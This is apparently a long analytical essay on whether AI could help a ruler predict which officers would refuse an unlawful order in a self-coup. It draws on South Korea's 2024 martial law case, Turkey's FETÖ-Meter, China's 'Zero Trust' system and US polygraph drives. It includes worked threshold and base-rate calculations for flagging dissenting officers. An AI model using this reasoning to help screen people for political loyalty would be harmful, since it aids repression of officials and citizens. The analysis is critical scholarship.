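| Park An-su | Army chief of staff and martial law commander | Issued the decree and asked police to close the Assembly | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-keun | Army Special Warfare Command | Took the leading part in trying to stop the vote | 9 years |

Kwak got the shortest term because he confessed early and his testimony helped establish what had happened. Prosecutors had wanted 20 to 30 years for each man, and said they would study the judgment before deciding whether to appeal.

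The judges in Lee's case gave him some credit because the troops were unarmed and used no direct force. But they attributed this to the passivity of field commanders and soldiers and to citizens' resistance, so it did not clear him of responsibility. In the court's view, then, the operation failed partly because people below the generals did only the minimum. That is a form of refusal, which makes the ruling relevant to loyalty surveillance.

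The judges also found too little evidence that Park had joined in any planning before the declaration, though prosecutors had linked his appointment to talks between Yoon, Kim and the generals. If the judges are right, Park, who was in charge of martial law, went along without anyone having recruited him. He did not comply fully, however, and forbade the special forces to use tasers and blank rounds.

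Yoon received a life sentence on 19 February 2026 for leading the insurrection. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the court found insurrection because he sent the army to the Assembly to stop it from functioning. An unlawful declaration of martial law would not have been enough by itself. The judges rejected the prosecutors' claim that Yoon planned a long-term dictatorship, according to Dutch Caribbean News.

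EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) reports that prosecutors have asked the court for the death penalty and that its ruling is due on 26 January 2027. Yoon maintains that the declaration was within his powers. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his prison sentence in a separate case about the cabinet meeting.

The most recent decision, on 4 December 2026, concerned drones that the military flew into North Korea in 2024. An appeals court agreed that Yoon had approved the flights to create conditions for martial law, but cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 and Yeo's from 15 to 10, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). In October 2026, a court acquitted two former generals because prosecutors had not shown that the generals meant to undermine the constitutional order.

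The Command is due to be abolished. In January 2026 a defence ministry committee recommended moving its investigators to another body and giving counterintelligence to a new agency led by a civilian. Background checks across the whole military would end, and the ministry's inspector general would run reduced checks on generals, limited to basic data. The committee wanted to finish the restructuring within the year. A security expert who spoke to Hwang anonymously thought that ending the central checks might be justified, but warned that splitting up the Command's other work could slow the hunt for North Korean spies. A military official doubted that the restructuring would change much, since all the new bodies would answer to one official under the defence minister.

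### Did the screening stop too high up?

The screening may have worked on the people it covered. The Command studied generals, and the generals in the key posts obeyed. The attempt then ran into trouble with brigade commanders, a colonel and ordinary soldiers, about whom the Command seems to have known much less. The Georgetown article fits this reading, since it describes a top leadership that readily accepted Yoon's orders and cites reports that many soldiers in the lower ranks refused theirs. If so, monitoring a few levels further down might have shown Yoon where the trouble would come from, and AI would make such monitoring affordable.

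This argument has some merit, but it gives the files more credit than the evidence supports. Nobody has shown that screening put the five commanders in their posts or kept them there. Prosecutors say the personnel document was written on the assumption that three of them would stay, which suggests that someone had already chosen them, perhaps because of old acquaintance. Park apparently obeyed without any preparation. As Grewal found in Tunisia, generals may carry out a president's order mainly because it comes from the president.

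The files also recorded generals' home regions and ties to the Democratic Party, which are some evidence of how a general votes but much weaker evidence of whether he would have a legislator carried out of parliament. The entry on Kang is the only known one that dealt directly with martial law, and prosecutors now accuse him of helping to impose it.

The files were allegedly used for targeting, to hold back some careers and advance others. The charges don't describe anyone using them to estimate whether troops would obey on the night of the self-coup, so the case provides little evidence about timing.

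The rival interpretation is that loyalty screening in November could not have detected the officers' refusal, because they decided on the spot in December. The special forces left their bases believing their mission concerned North Korea. The order to remove legislators came later, by telephone, when the building was already filling up and crowds stood outside. "We cannot proceed" may have been as much a report about the crowd as a statement of conscience.

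This reading also goes a bit too far. In the sympathetic account, Colonel Cho recognised an unlawful order within minutes, and people who do that usually already had some conviction. South Koreans also remember the Gwangju Uprising of 1980, when soldiers killed more than 100 civilians. Anyone could reasonably have guessed, without reading any messages, that many soldiers would be slow to use force against civilians and legislators. But that guess would have applied to most units, not to a few suspect officers whom Yoon could have left behind.

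The second reading therefore looks stronger for the soldiers. The first still has some force for the colonels and brigadiers between the generals and the troops, since there were only a handful of them and their earlier conduct may have held clues. Even for them, it is hard to say what a correct forecast would have been. In August 2026 prosecutors charged Colonel Cho with a key role in the insurrection. They argue that his conduct "cannot be seen as refusal of orders", according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge": Colonel Cho Seonghyun Referred to Trial*. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports that the evidence against him includes relaying Lee's order to deploy and telling units waiting at the bridge to leave their firearms in the vehicles and take batons. He may well have obeyed early in the night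 and held back later.

The defence ministry ran into similar limits on a larger scale. More than 120 staff spent six months examining about 860 officers from 24 units and agencies, and concluded that about 180 had been involved. The general who led the ministry's investigators admitted that their lack of powers of compulsion limited what they could establish. They were investigating what officers had already done, which ought to be easier than predicting what officers will do.

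Better information might also have changed less than the first reading implies. From an accurate report on the lower ranks, Yoon would probably have learned that many soldiers would be slow to follow orders. That was a reason to stay within the law, but it is doubtful that he would have listened. If Yeo's testimony is true, senior commanders opposed martial law a month before the declaration, and one was ready to leave the army over it. Either Yoon knew this and went ahead, or he was never told, in which case the problem was the people who relayed information from the files to him.

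## Can AI tell who would refuse an unlawful order?

South Korea's military counterintelligence service had General Kang's objection to martial law on file, and prosecutors now accuse him of helping to impose it. A service with better data and modern AI might have predicted his conduct correctly. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes the most developed case for doubting this, arguing that rulers who use AI face a "calibration dilemma". The paper is about governments that monitor whole populations, mostly in China, so it's unclear how much of its argument applies to a few hundred officers.

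### Why sceptics doubt that AI can find a ruler's opponents

A predictive system gives each person a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a person counts as a risk. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives, meaning disloyal people passed as loyal, but increases false positives, meaning loyal people flagged as disloyal.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that falsely accusing loyal people and missing real opponents are both politically damaging. False accusations build up grievances, overwhelm the security services with alerts and teach people that obedience will not protect them. Missed opponents leave the ruler with a false sense of security. Better software can shift the trade-off between the two errors but cannot remove it.

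They think the dilemma produces "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control and then abruptly loosens it. Their main example is China's health codes, which gave people a green, yellow or red status that decided whether they could travel during the Covid pandemic. Rigid cut-offs confined people without clear explanation, protests broke out in November 2022, and within weeks the government lifted many restrictions. The example illustrates how a crude threshold can provoke a backlash, but it is only indirect evidence about predicting political behaviour because the codes were meant to track infection.

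The best-known part of their argument concerns rare events. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and correctly classifies 99% of threats and 99% of everyone else. It will probably catch all ten threats, but it will also wrongly flag about 10,000 innocent people, 1% of the rest. Only about one flagged person in a thousand will be a real threat. This happens because the base rate, the share of people scanned who are real threats, is only one in 100,000.

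They overstate the case when they write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." The 10,000 false alarms come from the 1% error rate, and a system that was wrong once in 10,000 times would produce about 100. Their argument therefore also assumes that political prediction will never become that accurate. Even the inaccurate list has some use, since it is a hundredth as long as the original list of a million names. A security service could have AI recheck everyone on it, although rechecking the same records would repeat many of the same mistakes.

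Disloyalty also becomes harder to detect once people learn which words, contacts or movements attract attention. They avoid them, for example by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, made a similar point to Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, calling the contest between governments and citizens "a cat and mouse game".

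The data may also be wrong before any system analyses it. Local officials have a reason to leave trouble out of their reports when leaders demand stability, and may exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest, which made the codes inaccurate as health data. Companies that sell surveillance software may also overstate its reliability.

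Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that AI helps authoritarian rulers in some settings. It can confirm a suspect's identity and sort leads for human investigators. They consider it far less reliable at picking out risky people from millions of citizens whom nobody yet suspects.

### Two hundred officers instead of a million citizens

Rare events are much less of a problem among officers, because many might refuse a plainly unlawful order. Suppose that 60 of 200 senior officers would refuse, and that a test correctly classifies 80% of those who would refuse and 80% of those who would obey. It flags 48 of the 60 refusers and wrongly flags 28 of the 140 officers who would obey, so 63% of the 76 officers on the list would refuse. This test is much less accurate than the one that scanned a million people, but it produces a far better list because 30% of the officers would refuse.

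The list is much less useful for finding refusers if there are few of them. If only four of the 200 officers would refuse, the same test will flag about three of them along with 39 loyal officers. A leader with such an obedient army would have little need for the list, unless one of the four commanded the troops in the capital. Plot detection has this problem in almost any army, because few officers are actively conspiring even where many would refuse an order.

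Choosing a threshold is as awkward with 200 officers as with a million citizens. The table shows roughly what the same test would produce at three thresholds, assuming each group's scores follow a bell curve.

| Threshold | Refusers flagged | Refusers missed | Loyal officers flagged | Share of flagged officers who would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 30 | 7 | 81% |
| Middle | 48 | 12 | 28 | 63% |
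| Low | 57 | 3 | 70 | 45% |

With the high threshold, most names on the list are correct, but half the refusers are missing. The low threshold catches nearly all the refusers, but most of the people it lists are loyal. Mistakes also have different consequences here than in a whole population. A government can wrong thousands of ordinary citizens and survive, but a loyal general who learns that he is under suspicion has troops and friends who could help him resist. Even a single missed refuser may command units that the self-coup depends on.

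Identifying known suspects differs from predicting which officers would refuse an unlawful order, even though every senior officer has a name, a photograph and a career file. Whether a face matches a photograph is already settled, but an officer may not yet have decided whether he would refuse.

Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, is less sceptical. Civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot perfectly observe their preferences or behaviour, and Nagawa argues that AI is making both easier to observe by merging and analysing records once held in separate systems. The argument is most convincing about behaviour. An official who has already delayed a directive or leaked a document may have left traces in several databases, and past resistance is probably a good predictor of future resistance. But many of the officers who matter in a self-coup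 have never received an unlawful order, so there is no record of how they responded to one.

### What people hide from a watchful government

Surveillance also changes what people are willing to reveal. Anastasopoulos and Lian apply the economist Timur Kuran's idea of preference falsification to AI. They argue that if citizens pretend to be loyal, every measure of their compliance misleads the ruler about how discontented they are.

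Concealment seems to be common. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) surveyed Chinese social media users, and 90.4% of the 523 who gave valid answers admitted to censoring themselves at least a little. Their reasons included avoiding a suspended account or a police summons, and an officer also has a career and a pension to lose.

The best evidence that such concealment makes AI less accurate comes from an earlier experiment by Eddie Yang, a political scientist now at Purdue University. The experiment, which drew attention in 2023, tested how well AI recognises politically sensitive posts. That is a very different task from predicting what a particular person will do.

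Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes a study by Yang of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Yang scored how sensitive the posts were with a model that a Chinese social media company used, then examined how the accuracy of a censor's AI depended on the data available to it.

The AI's accuracy fell as existing censorship and repression increased. The drop was larger in times of crisis, "when people reveal their true preferences", according to Yang's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Adding more censored posts barely helped, but accuracy improved significantly with the addition of Chinese-language posts on similar subjects from Twitter, where Chinese censorship did not apply. A more recent abstract by Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian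 Control*, reports the same pattern.

AI learns to recognize dissent from examples, but frightened people censor themselves and leave few examples in the data. When a crisis makes them speak openly, they use language that is rare in the system's training data. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the same imbalance and notes that foreign posts can only partly correct it.

A self-coup is a crisis of this kind. Messages that officers wrote in quiet years may contain few signs of how they would talk, let alone act, during the coup. There is also no obvious equivalent of the Twitter data. Officers in freer countries write openly about unlawful orders, but they serve under different laws and risk different punishments.

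Two differences from the Weibo case favour the leader. Yang studied public posts, while a security service can read private messages, in which officers may be franker. Current language models have also been trained on a vast amount of text written free of censorship, so they depend less on local examples than the systems of 2023 did. Neither difference helps with an officer who puts nothing in writing, and senior officers know better than most people how surveillance works. Private notes can be ambiguous too, as the dispute over the entry on General Yeo's phone shows.

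AI might reduce one kind of distortion, the filtering of bad news by the people who pass it up. Roberts told Truex that automated surveillance spares a government from relying on humans who may have their own incentives. But Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, an essay on work with the security expert Bruce Schneier, warns that the engineers running the system would decide which threats it flags and how the information reaches the ruler, who could not check their technical work. A president would then have to trust a few engineers as well as an intelligence chief.

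### What language models can infer from a person's writing

Researchers have not tested AI on officers' willingness to refuse an order. They have tested it on easier questions, and it does best on party allegiance. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two language models judge from people's online writing whether they leaned Republican or Democratic. The sample included 3,511 users of a debating site who had stated their party and nearly 2,000 Reddit users picked from partisan forums.

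The researchers scored the answers with F1, which penalizes both false and missed identifications. Guessing would score about 0.5, and perfect answers would score 1. GPT-4o, the better model, scored 0.75 for the debaters and 0.83 for the Reddit users when given their writing about politics. It did nearly as well with their writing on other subjects, scoring about 0.69 and 0.80. A single text was much less informative, with scores of 0.65 and 0.62.

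GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. However, the sample made the task easier. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied people who are more willing than average to reveal their allegiance, whereas an officer under surveillance has good reason to hide his. The result suggests that a test can be right 80% of the time about a political leaning that people display fairly openly. South Korea's files on generals recorded the same kind of leaning, which is different from willingness to obey.

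AI is considerably worse at inferring personality, values and moods. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained to infer them from people's writing. Its inferences had an average correlation of 0.39 with the writers' ratings of themselves, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three of the most advanced models at the time, scored between 0.32 and 0.35.

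All the models also made people look more alike than they were. The spread of Chiron's personality scores was 57% of the spread in people's own ratings, and for the three advanced models it was about 40%. This makes unusual people harder to identify, because their scores are pulled towards the average.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict a person's answers to questions the researchers had held back. Chiron was right 50% of the time, compared with 39 to 42% for the advanced models. On four questionnaires it had not been trained to predict, its accuracy fell to 39%. Most of the predictions were of survey answers, though the researchers call this predicting behaviour. They write that nobody may use Chiron for covert surveillance.

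Suppose that 60 of 200 officers would refuse an unlawful order, and that AI could infer their willingness to refuse as accurately as Chiron infers personality, with a correlation of 0.39. If a security service flagged the 60 officers with the highest scores, about 28 of them would refuse, assuming that scores and willingness both follow a bell curve. Choosing 60 officers at random would find 18 on average.

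Much more information about each person does not necessarily help. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins", language models that each imitate one real person, from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies and compared their answers on 164 outcomes. The average correlation was 0.20, which in the example would mean finding about 23 refusers instead of 18.

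They also measured how close each twin's answers came to the real ones. The twins scored 74.8%. A model given only 14 basic facts, such as age, income and political party, scored 74.6%, and one given no information about the person scored 73.4%. Random answers scored 62.9%, so a score that sounds high may reflect almost no knowledge of the individual. However, using the full set of answers instead of only the basic facts raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.20.

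*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a more favourable earlier test of digital twins from the same group of about 2,000 Americans. The twins were about 72% accurate, or 88% as consistent with people's answers as people were with their own when asked the same questions twice. That test did not compare the twins with a model given only basic facts. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which covers personality tests, also warns about low average error. In many of its trials, the models stayed close to what is typical of people in general, although GPT-4 did better on some traits.

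Another study, which built twins from two-hour interviews, found a much higher correlation. But Peng and colleagues point out that the study compared each person's answers across many questions. A twin can score well on that measure by reproducing which things most people approve of more than others. Finding refusers requires comparing many people's answers to a single question, which is how Peng and colleagues calculated their own figure.

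Ye and colleagues tested models from late 2026, so old technology alone does not explain these weak results. The results may still understate what a security service could do, because the researchers worked with essays, online posts and questionnaires, while a service might hold years of an officer's messages, contacts and movements.

### The distance between an attitude and an act

Even a security service that knew an officer's attitudes perfectly would still have to predict what he would do. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) points out that language models learn from what people have written, which includes no direct record of what they did. People often write about their own actions, which gives the models some indirect evidence of behavior. But few officers write about disobeying orders, and those who do usually have a reason to present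 themselves well.

*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a study of programmes that help people change their health habits, compared predictions by language models and human judges with what participants did. The models predicted about as well as the judges, and both fell short of the real data. The researchers attribute the remaining error to the gap between imagining an action and carrying it out. If they are right, a more capable model would not necessarily eliminate that error. The study is about everyday habits, though, and someone facing a possible prison sentence may be more or less predictable.

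In Stanley Milgram's experiment at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Psychology students who heard the procedure described predicted that about 1% would continue to the highest level, but 26 of the 40 participants did. The students judged what sort of person would do such a thing and underestimated the pressure of the situation. A service that infers character from an officer's messages could make the same mistake. It could also overestimate obedience, as the soldiers' restraint in Seoul suggests.

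Training AI on past refusals would directly avoid this problem, but there are few to learn from. Goldsmith's list contains 147 self-coups since 1950, spread across many countries and decades, so most armies have experienced one or none. Refusals in Guatemala in 1993 may not help much in predicting what officers elsewhere would do, since they serve under different laws and fear different sanctions. When a leader considers a self-coup but doesn't attempt it, there is no refusal to train on.

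South Korea's defence ministry investigated about 860 officers after the events of December 2024, so this one well-documented case might in principle provide hundreds of examples for an AI system to learn from. Even in this case, it is hard to say who refused an unlawful order. Before a system could learn from Colonel Cho's record, for example, someone would have to decide whether he refused.

A language model can forecast whether an officer would obey an unlawful order without examples of officers who have faced one, by reasoning from its general knowledge of people and armies. However, the leader could test the forecast only by giving such an order. If the model gives each of 50 officers an 80% chance of obeying, the leader can't find out beforehand whether about 40 of them would.

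### Errors that spoil timing and errors that spoil targeting

These errors matter less when the leader is deciding when to act, which takes only an estimate of overall support, than when deciding whom to act against, which takes names. In the example of 200 officers, the test flagged 76, or 38%, although only 30% would refuse. The test would flag 20% if nobody would refuse and 80% if everybody would. The result of 38% is 18 points into that 60-point range, so the true share who would refuse is (38% − 20%) ÷ 60% = 30%. Epidemiologists correct for imperfect medical tests in the same way.

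The estimate is exactly right even though the test misjudged 40 of the 200 officers. Real results would vary by chance, but if the test's errors are independent, an estimate from 200 officers would usually fall within about nine percentage points of the truth. The correction does not fix the list of names, which still includes 28 loyal officers and omits 12 refusers.

Some public opinion research also suggests that overall shares are easier to predict than individuals. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested models' estimates of how willing people in 125 countries believe others are to pay for climate action. Claude's estimates were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, about the same as a simple statistical model's, while GPT's and Gemini's were off by 13 to 15 points. The researchers could tell which model to trust because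 they had survey results for each country, but a leader has no such survey of who would disobey.

Concealment causes an error that the correction cannot remove. Suppose some refusers hide their views so well that the test catches only half of the 60. It then flags 30 refusers and, as before, 28 loyal officers, which is 58 in total, or 29% of those tested. A leader who still believes that the test catches 80% of refusers will calculate (29% − 20%) ÷ 60% = 15%, half the true share. The leader cannot detect the mistake from the result, and testing more officers would only increase confidence in the wrong figure.

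Overzealous informants would push the estimate the other way. If the test wrongly flagged 30% of loyal officers instead of 20%, it would flag 90 officers in all, and the same calculation would give 42%. Fear among the people being watched therefore makes an attempt look safer than it is, and exaggeration by informants makes it look more dangerous. A leader might get either error, or both, without knowing how large they are.

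Timing suffers most from errors like these, which affect many officers in the same direction. It also suffers when only a few people matter. With 20 commanders instead of 200, the estimate could easily miss the true share by almost 30 points by chance, even if nobody hid anything. Targeting suffers from every error, including the independent ones that cancel out in the total. If half the refusers escape detection, nearly half the officers on the list are loyal, and the list probably omits the most careful refusers, some of whom may have been thinking about refusal for a long time.

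Rulers partly cause this concealment themselves. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments gain much of their power over citizens by making surveillance seem all-seeing, because people censor themselves when they think someone may be watching. A leader could frighten officers in the same way, but frightened officers would reveal less about how they would respond to an unlawful order.

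## Programmes that have monitored the loyalty of officials and officers

Governments have already tried to sort their own officers and officials by loyalty. The best-documented system was a spreadsheet, and no publicly known programme involves an AI system guiding a self-coup. The relevant questions about each programme are whether it was meant to detect past acts or predict future ones, whether anyone checked its accuracy, how the people under scrutiny responded, and whether it played any part in an attempt to seize power.

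The evidence on these programmes is uneven. Turkish officials explained their system in public. Most of what outsiders know about China's system comes from unnamed researchers who worked on it. Several reports on American agencies rely on anonymous sources whose accounts the agencies have denied or sidestepped.

### Turkey's FETÖ-Meter

In July 2016 part of Turkey's military tried to overthrow President Erdoğan's government. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in exile, whose movement it calls the Fethullahist Terrorist Organisation, or FETÖ. The official count of participants was 8,651 soldiers, about 1.5% of the armed forces. The government also wanted to find secret Gülenists among the rest, and Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, who ran the navy's personnel department, had designed a tool to identify them.

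*Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021), a study for the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes this tool, the FETÖ-Meter. Yaycı explained it in several interviews and confirmed that a scorecard printed in a pro-government journalist's book was genuine, so its existence is not in doubt. It was an Excel sheet that added up fixed points, although the study's foreword calls it artificial intelligence.

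A unit in Yaycı's department started using it in September 2016. According to Turkey's state news agency, the unit profiled at least 810,000 people. It drew on data from 16 ministries and 25 other public institutions, and on phone and internet records for about a million numbers. Yaycı said a written request was enough to get the data. Turkut and Yıldız argue that no law gave the navy this power.

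Officers who scored below 1 point stayed under observation, and those between 1 and 2 faced a thorough investigation. A score between 2 and 3 meant suspension or dismissal, and 3 or more meant dismissal. Yaycı put the number of main criteria at 97, with about 290 subsidiary ones, while the printed scorecard had 58 and just over 200. These are some of them:

| Item in the officer's record | Points |
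|---|---|
| Using or downloading ByLock, a messaging app that the government ties to the movement | 4 |
| Donating to an organisation that an emergency decree had closed | 3 |
| Suspicious conduct during the coup attempt | 1.8–3 |
| A relative whom an emergency decree had dismissed | 0.05–2.5 |
| An account at Bank Asya, which belonged to businessmen in the movement | 0.05–2 |
| Fluctuating grades in foreign-language exams | 0.8–1.5 |
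| Training at the academy for general staff officers | 0.15–0.7 |
| High ratings from superiors | 0.2–0.6 |
| Early promotion | 0.1–0.3 |
| A NATO, attaché or other foreign posting | 0.1–0.3 |
| Work in intelligence or another sensitive unit | 0.05–0.3 |
| Marrying within six months, with little or no engagement | 0.05 |

Using ByLock was enough on its own for dismissal. However, the maximum marks for staff training, ratings, early promotion, a foreign posting and sensitive work added up to 2.2, which also meant suspension or dismissal for an officer with no known tie to the movement. The reasoning was presumably that Gülenists had advanced each other's careers, but these criteria would also have picked out many able officers who had done well without such help.

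The system screened for membership of an organisation, so it was closer to detecting plots than to predicting refusal. Only one of the criteria listed here concerned behaviour in a crisis, and it referred to a past crisis.

It is unclear how many people lost their posts because of the FETÖ-Meter. Turkey's defence minister said in April 2021 that the armed forces had summarily dismissed 21,650 officers since July 2016 and were processing another 3,157. Turkut and Yıldız count 20,311 dismissals and attribute them all to the FETÖ-Meter, but the press release for their study, Statewatch's *Turkey*, puts the number at more than 13,000. Attributing all 20,311 to the FETÖ-Meter seems too strong, because their count starts two months before the unit opened and they mention that the army used a separate tool, SORI, to track suspected Gülenists.

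### How accurate the scores were

No one has published a test of the FETÖ-Meter's accuracy. Turkut and Yıldız interviewed ten former naval officers found through personal contacts. All ten had lost their posts and left for Europe, and all denied any link to the movement. A group chosen this way can't be used to estimate an error rate, but some of the mistakes they described are hard to dismiss.

One officer's dismissal papers show that the navy asked the intelligence service whether he and about 2,000 others had used ByLock, then filed a criminal complaint against them without waiting for the answer. The intelligence service later reported finding no trace of the app on his phone. Another officer's file dated his Bank Asya account to 2017, after the bank had closed. An interviewee who had worked in the unit for three months said its lists included dead officers. After the coup attempt, the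 navy had promoted five of the ten or given them important posts.

A special commission reviewed appeals against dismissals across the public sector. By May 2021 it had decided 115,130 cases and accepted 14,072 of them, or 12%. It rejected the appeals of all ten interviewees. Turkut and Yıldız cite research that found the commission neither independent nor transparent, so its rejections are weak evidence that the dismissals were correct.

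The criminal courts acquitted far more often. According to the UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2025), by July 2023 Turkish courts had sentenced 122,632 people in the wider crackdown and acquitted 97,139, or 44% of the people in those two groups. The figures cover civilians as well as officers and may include people accused of links to other groups. Courts also need stronger proof than employers do. Even so, the high acquittal rate means the government probably did not have a precise way of identifying members.

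In September 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in the Yalçınkaya case that a conviction based on the use of ByLock had violated several articles of the European Convention, as Statewatch explains. The ruling concerned a criminal conviction rather than the scoring system, but it undermines the most heavily weighted item on the scorecard. Statewatch (2024) has since raised both the ByLock prosecutions and the FETÖ-Meter in a submission to the United Nations' review of Turkey's human rights record.

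### How Turkish officers reacted

The dismissals caused so much unrest in the navy that Yaycı toured its bases to explain the criteria. One briefing lasted more than six hours. When a commander objected that the system made no sense, Yaycı replied that an officer who claimed, for example, to have met his wife on a bus was certainly lying to hide that the movement had arranged the marriage. An interviewee who noticed a change of tone said Yaycı spent almost half of a later briefing urging officers to confess in return for a safe way out.

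Another interviewee said that senior personnel showed her pictures of captured officers whom their guards had beaten and humiliated, and told her they wanted to see her reaction. She tried to hide her feelings, but one of the personnel remarked that she seemed upset. This is a small example of preference falsification, which can work poorly in person.

The purge was clearly useful politically because it removed officers the government distrusted while Erdoğan ruled under a two-year state of emergency. But it followed a coup attempt against him, and nobody has shown that he used the scores to judge whether the army would obey an unlawful order or to decide when to act.

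The scores the president acted on may also have partly reflected a feud inside the navy. Yaycı personally chose the unit's staff, including officers whom prosecutors had charged in two earlier mass trials over alleged plots against the government. Several interviewees believe these officers were taking revenge with lists they had compiled years before. The interviewees have their own grievances, but Yaycı did say he had begun designing the system seven or eight years before the coup attempt.

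### China's search for corrupt officials

China's best-known system for monitoring officials looks for corruption, not disloyalty. The Chinese Academy of Sciences built it with the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies, and its researchers called it "Zero Trust". The fullest account is the South China Morning Post's 2019 article *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*. The system could cross-check more than 150 protected government databases and map officials' relationships. If an official's savings jumped, or a relative bid for a government contract, it estimated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities when that chance passed a set level.

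This programme also searches for things people have already done. It has a small predictive element, since a superior could use an early alert to steer someone away from bigger mistakes, according to one computer scientist involved.

Between 2012 and 2019, Zero Trust caught 8,721 government employees, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The party and state disciplined more than 1.4 million people over much the same period. Zero Trust's cases equalled about 0.6% of that total and came from 30 counties and cities that made up about 1% of the country. The comparison is crude because those places were mostly poor and remote, but it gives no sign that Zero Trust found corruption at an unusual rate.

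A researcher said the system was right in most cases but bad at explaining how it reached its conclusions. The newspaper gives no error rate. An official who used it said investigators treated its results only as a reference and checked them before deciding anything.

Officials resisted from the start. The researchers had confined the trial to places far from the centres of power to avoid a wider backlash. A disciplinary official in Jiangxi province said that no government official would hand over data willingly, though they usually gave in to "a bit of pressure". Some officials questioned whether any law allowed a computer to access sensitive databases. The researchers said that at least three local governments in Hunan province shut the system down, and one researcher guessed that they were uncomfortable with the technology. The local authorities did not respond to the newspaper.

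The people being monitored could do this because they also controlled the data and could turn the programme off. A president who wanted to monitor generals might face the same difficulty, since armies keep their own records. Turkey's navy avoided it because one of its own departments ran the programme, on an order from the navy's commander.

The Chinese government continues to pursue such tools. In January 2025 President Xi Jinping called for better means of fighting corruption, and new guidelines promote the use of AI against rigged bidding for public contracts, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. That month investigators in Zhejiang province detained a state asset administrator, Feng Jiang, after AI flagged several tenders, and found that Feng had taken bribes from bidders. The OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding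 in Zhejiang, China* (2026) lists this as one of multiple cases that the authorities verified. A state broadcaster chose to publicise these successes, and they give no indication of how often the AI raises false alarms. Kam (2025), in *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, describes a broader campaign that uses tools such as the Chinese language model DeepSeek.

An official's corruption record is not evidence of whether he is loyal. China Leadership Monitor suggests that officials promoted under Xi may be greedier and more reckless than others, and relates this to their beliefs about loyalty. A ruler could still use a corruption file as an excuse to remove someone he distrusted for other reasons. None of these accounts describes a system that scores Chinese officers on their politics, and none connects Zero Trust with a seizure of power.

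### Lie detectors in Washington

US programmes since 2025 have mostly looked for leakers. Their main tool has been the polygraph, which records physical reactions such as pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The results depend heavily on the examiner's judgment. An essay in Defense One (2025) describes agencies halting security clearances because of elevated reactions to a question, even without any documented disqualifying behaviour. Some applicants, when told that their chart looks odd, reveal minor secrets they had not planned to share.

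Courts generally don't admit polygraph results. George Maschke, a former Army interrogator, told the Associated Press (*Pentagon is the latest agency to announce a leak investigation*) that the tests often produce false positives and that officials have used them since the 1990s to scare people out of talking to reporters. Maschke campaigns against polygraphs and once failed one when applying to the FBI. But in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026), who spent 27 years at the CIA, also considers their use against leakers more theatre than fact.

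FBI director Kash Patel ordered polygraphs in April 2025 to find the sources of leaks, and a spokesperson cited the seriousness of the leaks, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025). Marcus, in *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty*, relays a New York Times report that the bureau had questioned dozens of staff by July and had asked one senior employee about any criticism of Patel. If the report is accurate, that question was close to a loyalty test, because criticising the director is not a leak.

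Defense One (2025) reported in November that Patel had waived the screening for his deputy and other senior staff. An employee in the FBI's Security Division filed a complaint alleging that the waivers broke agency policy. A leader can't use a test to check whether trusted people deserve that trust if they are exempt from it.

A Pentagon plan in October 2025 combined polygraphs with nondisclosure agreements. One opponent, Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the plan seemed aimed far more at ensuring loyalty to the administration's leaders than at catching foreign spies.

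In the summer of 2026, polygraph tests reached some of the people who would matter most in a self-coup. Investigators questioned several dozen officials, including commanders responsible for US forces in whole regions of the world (CBS News, *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*, 2026). Roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff, which serves the Joint Chiefs, were tested (Loving, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*, 2026). The questions concerned leaks to journalists about weapons stocks depleted by the war with Iran, not what a commander would do with an unlawful order (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon issues polygraph tests in hunt for leakers of munition shortages*).

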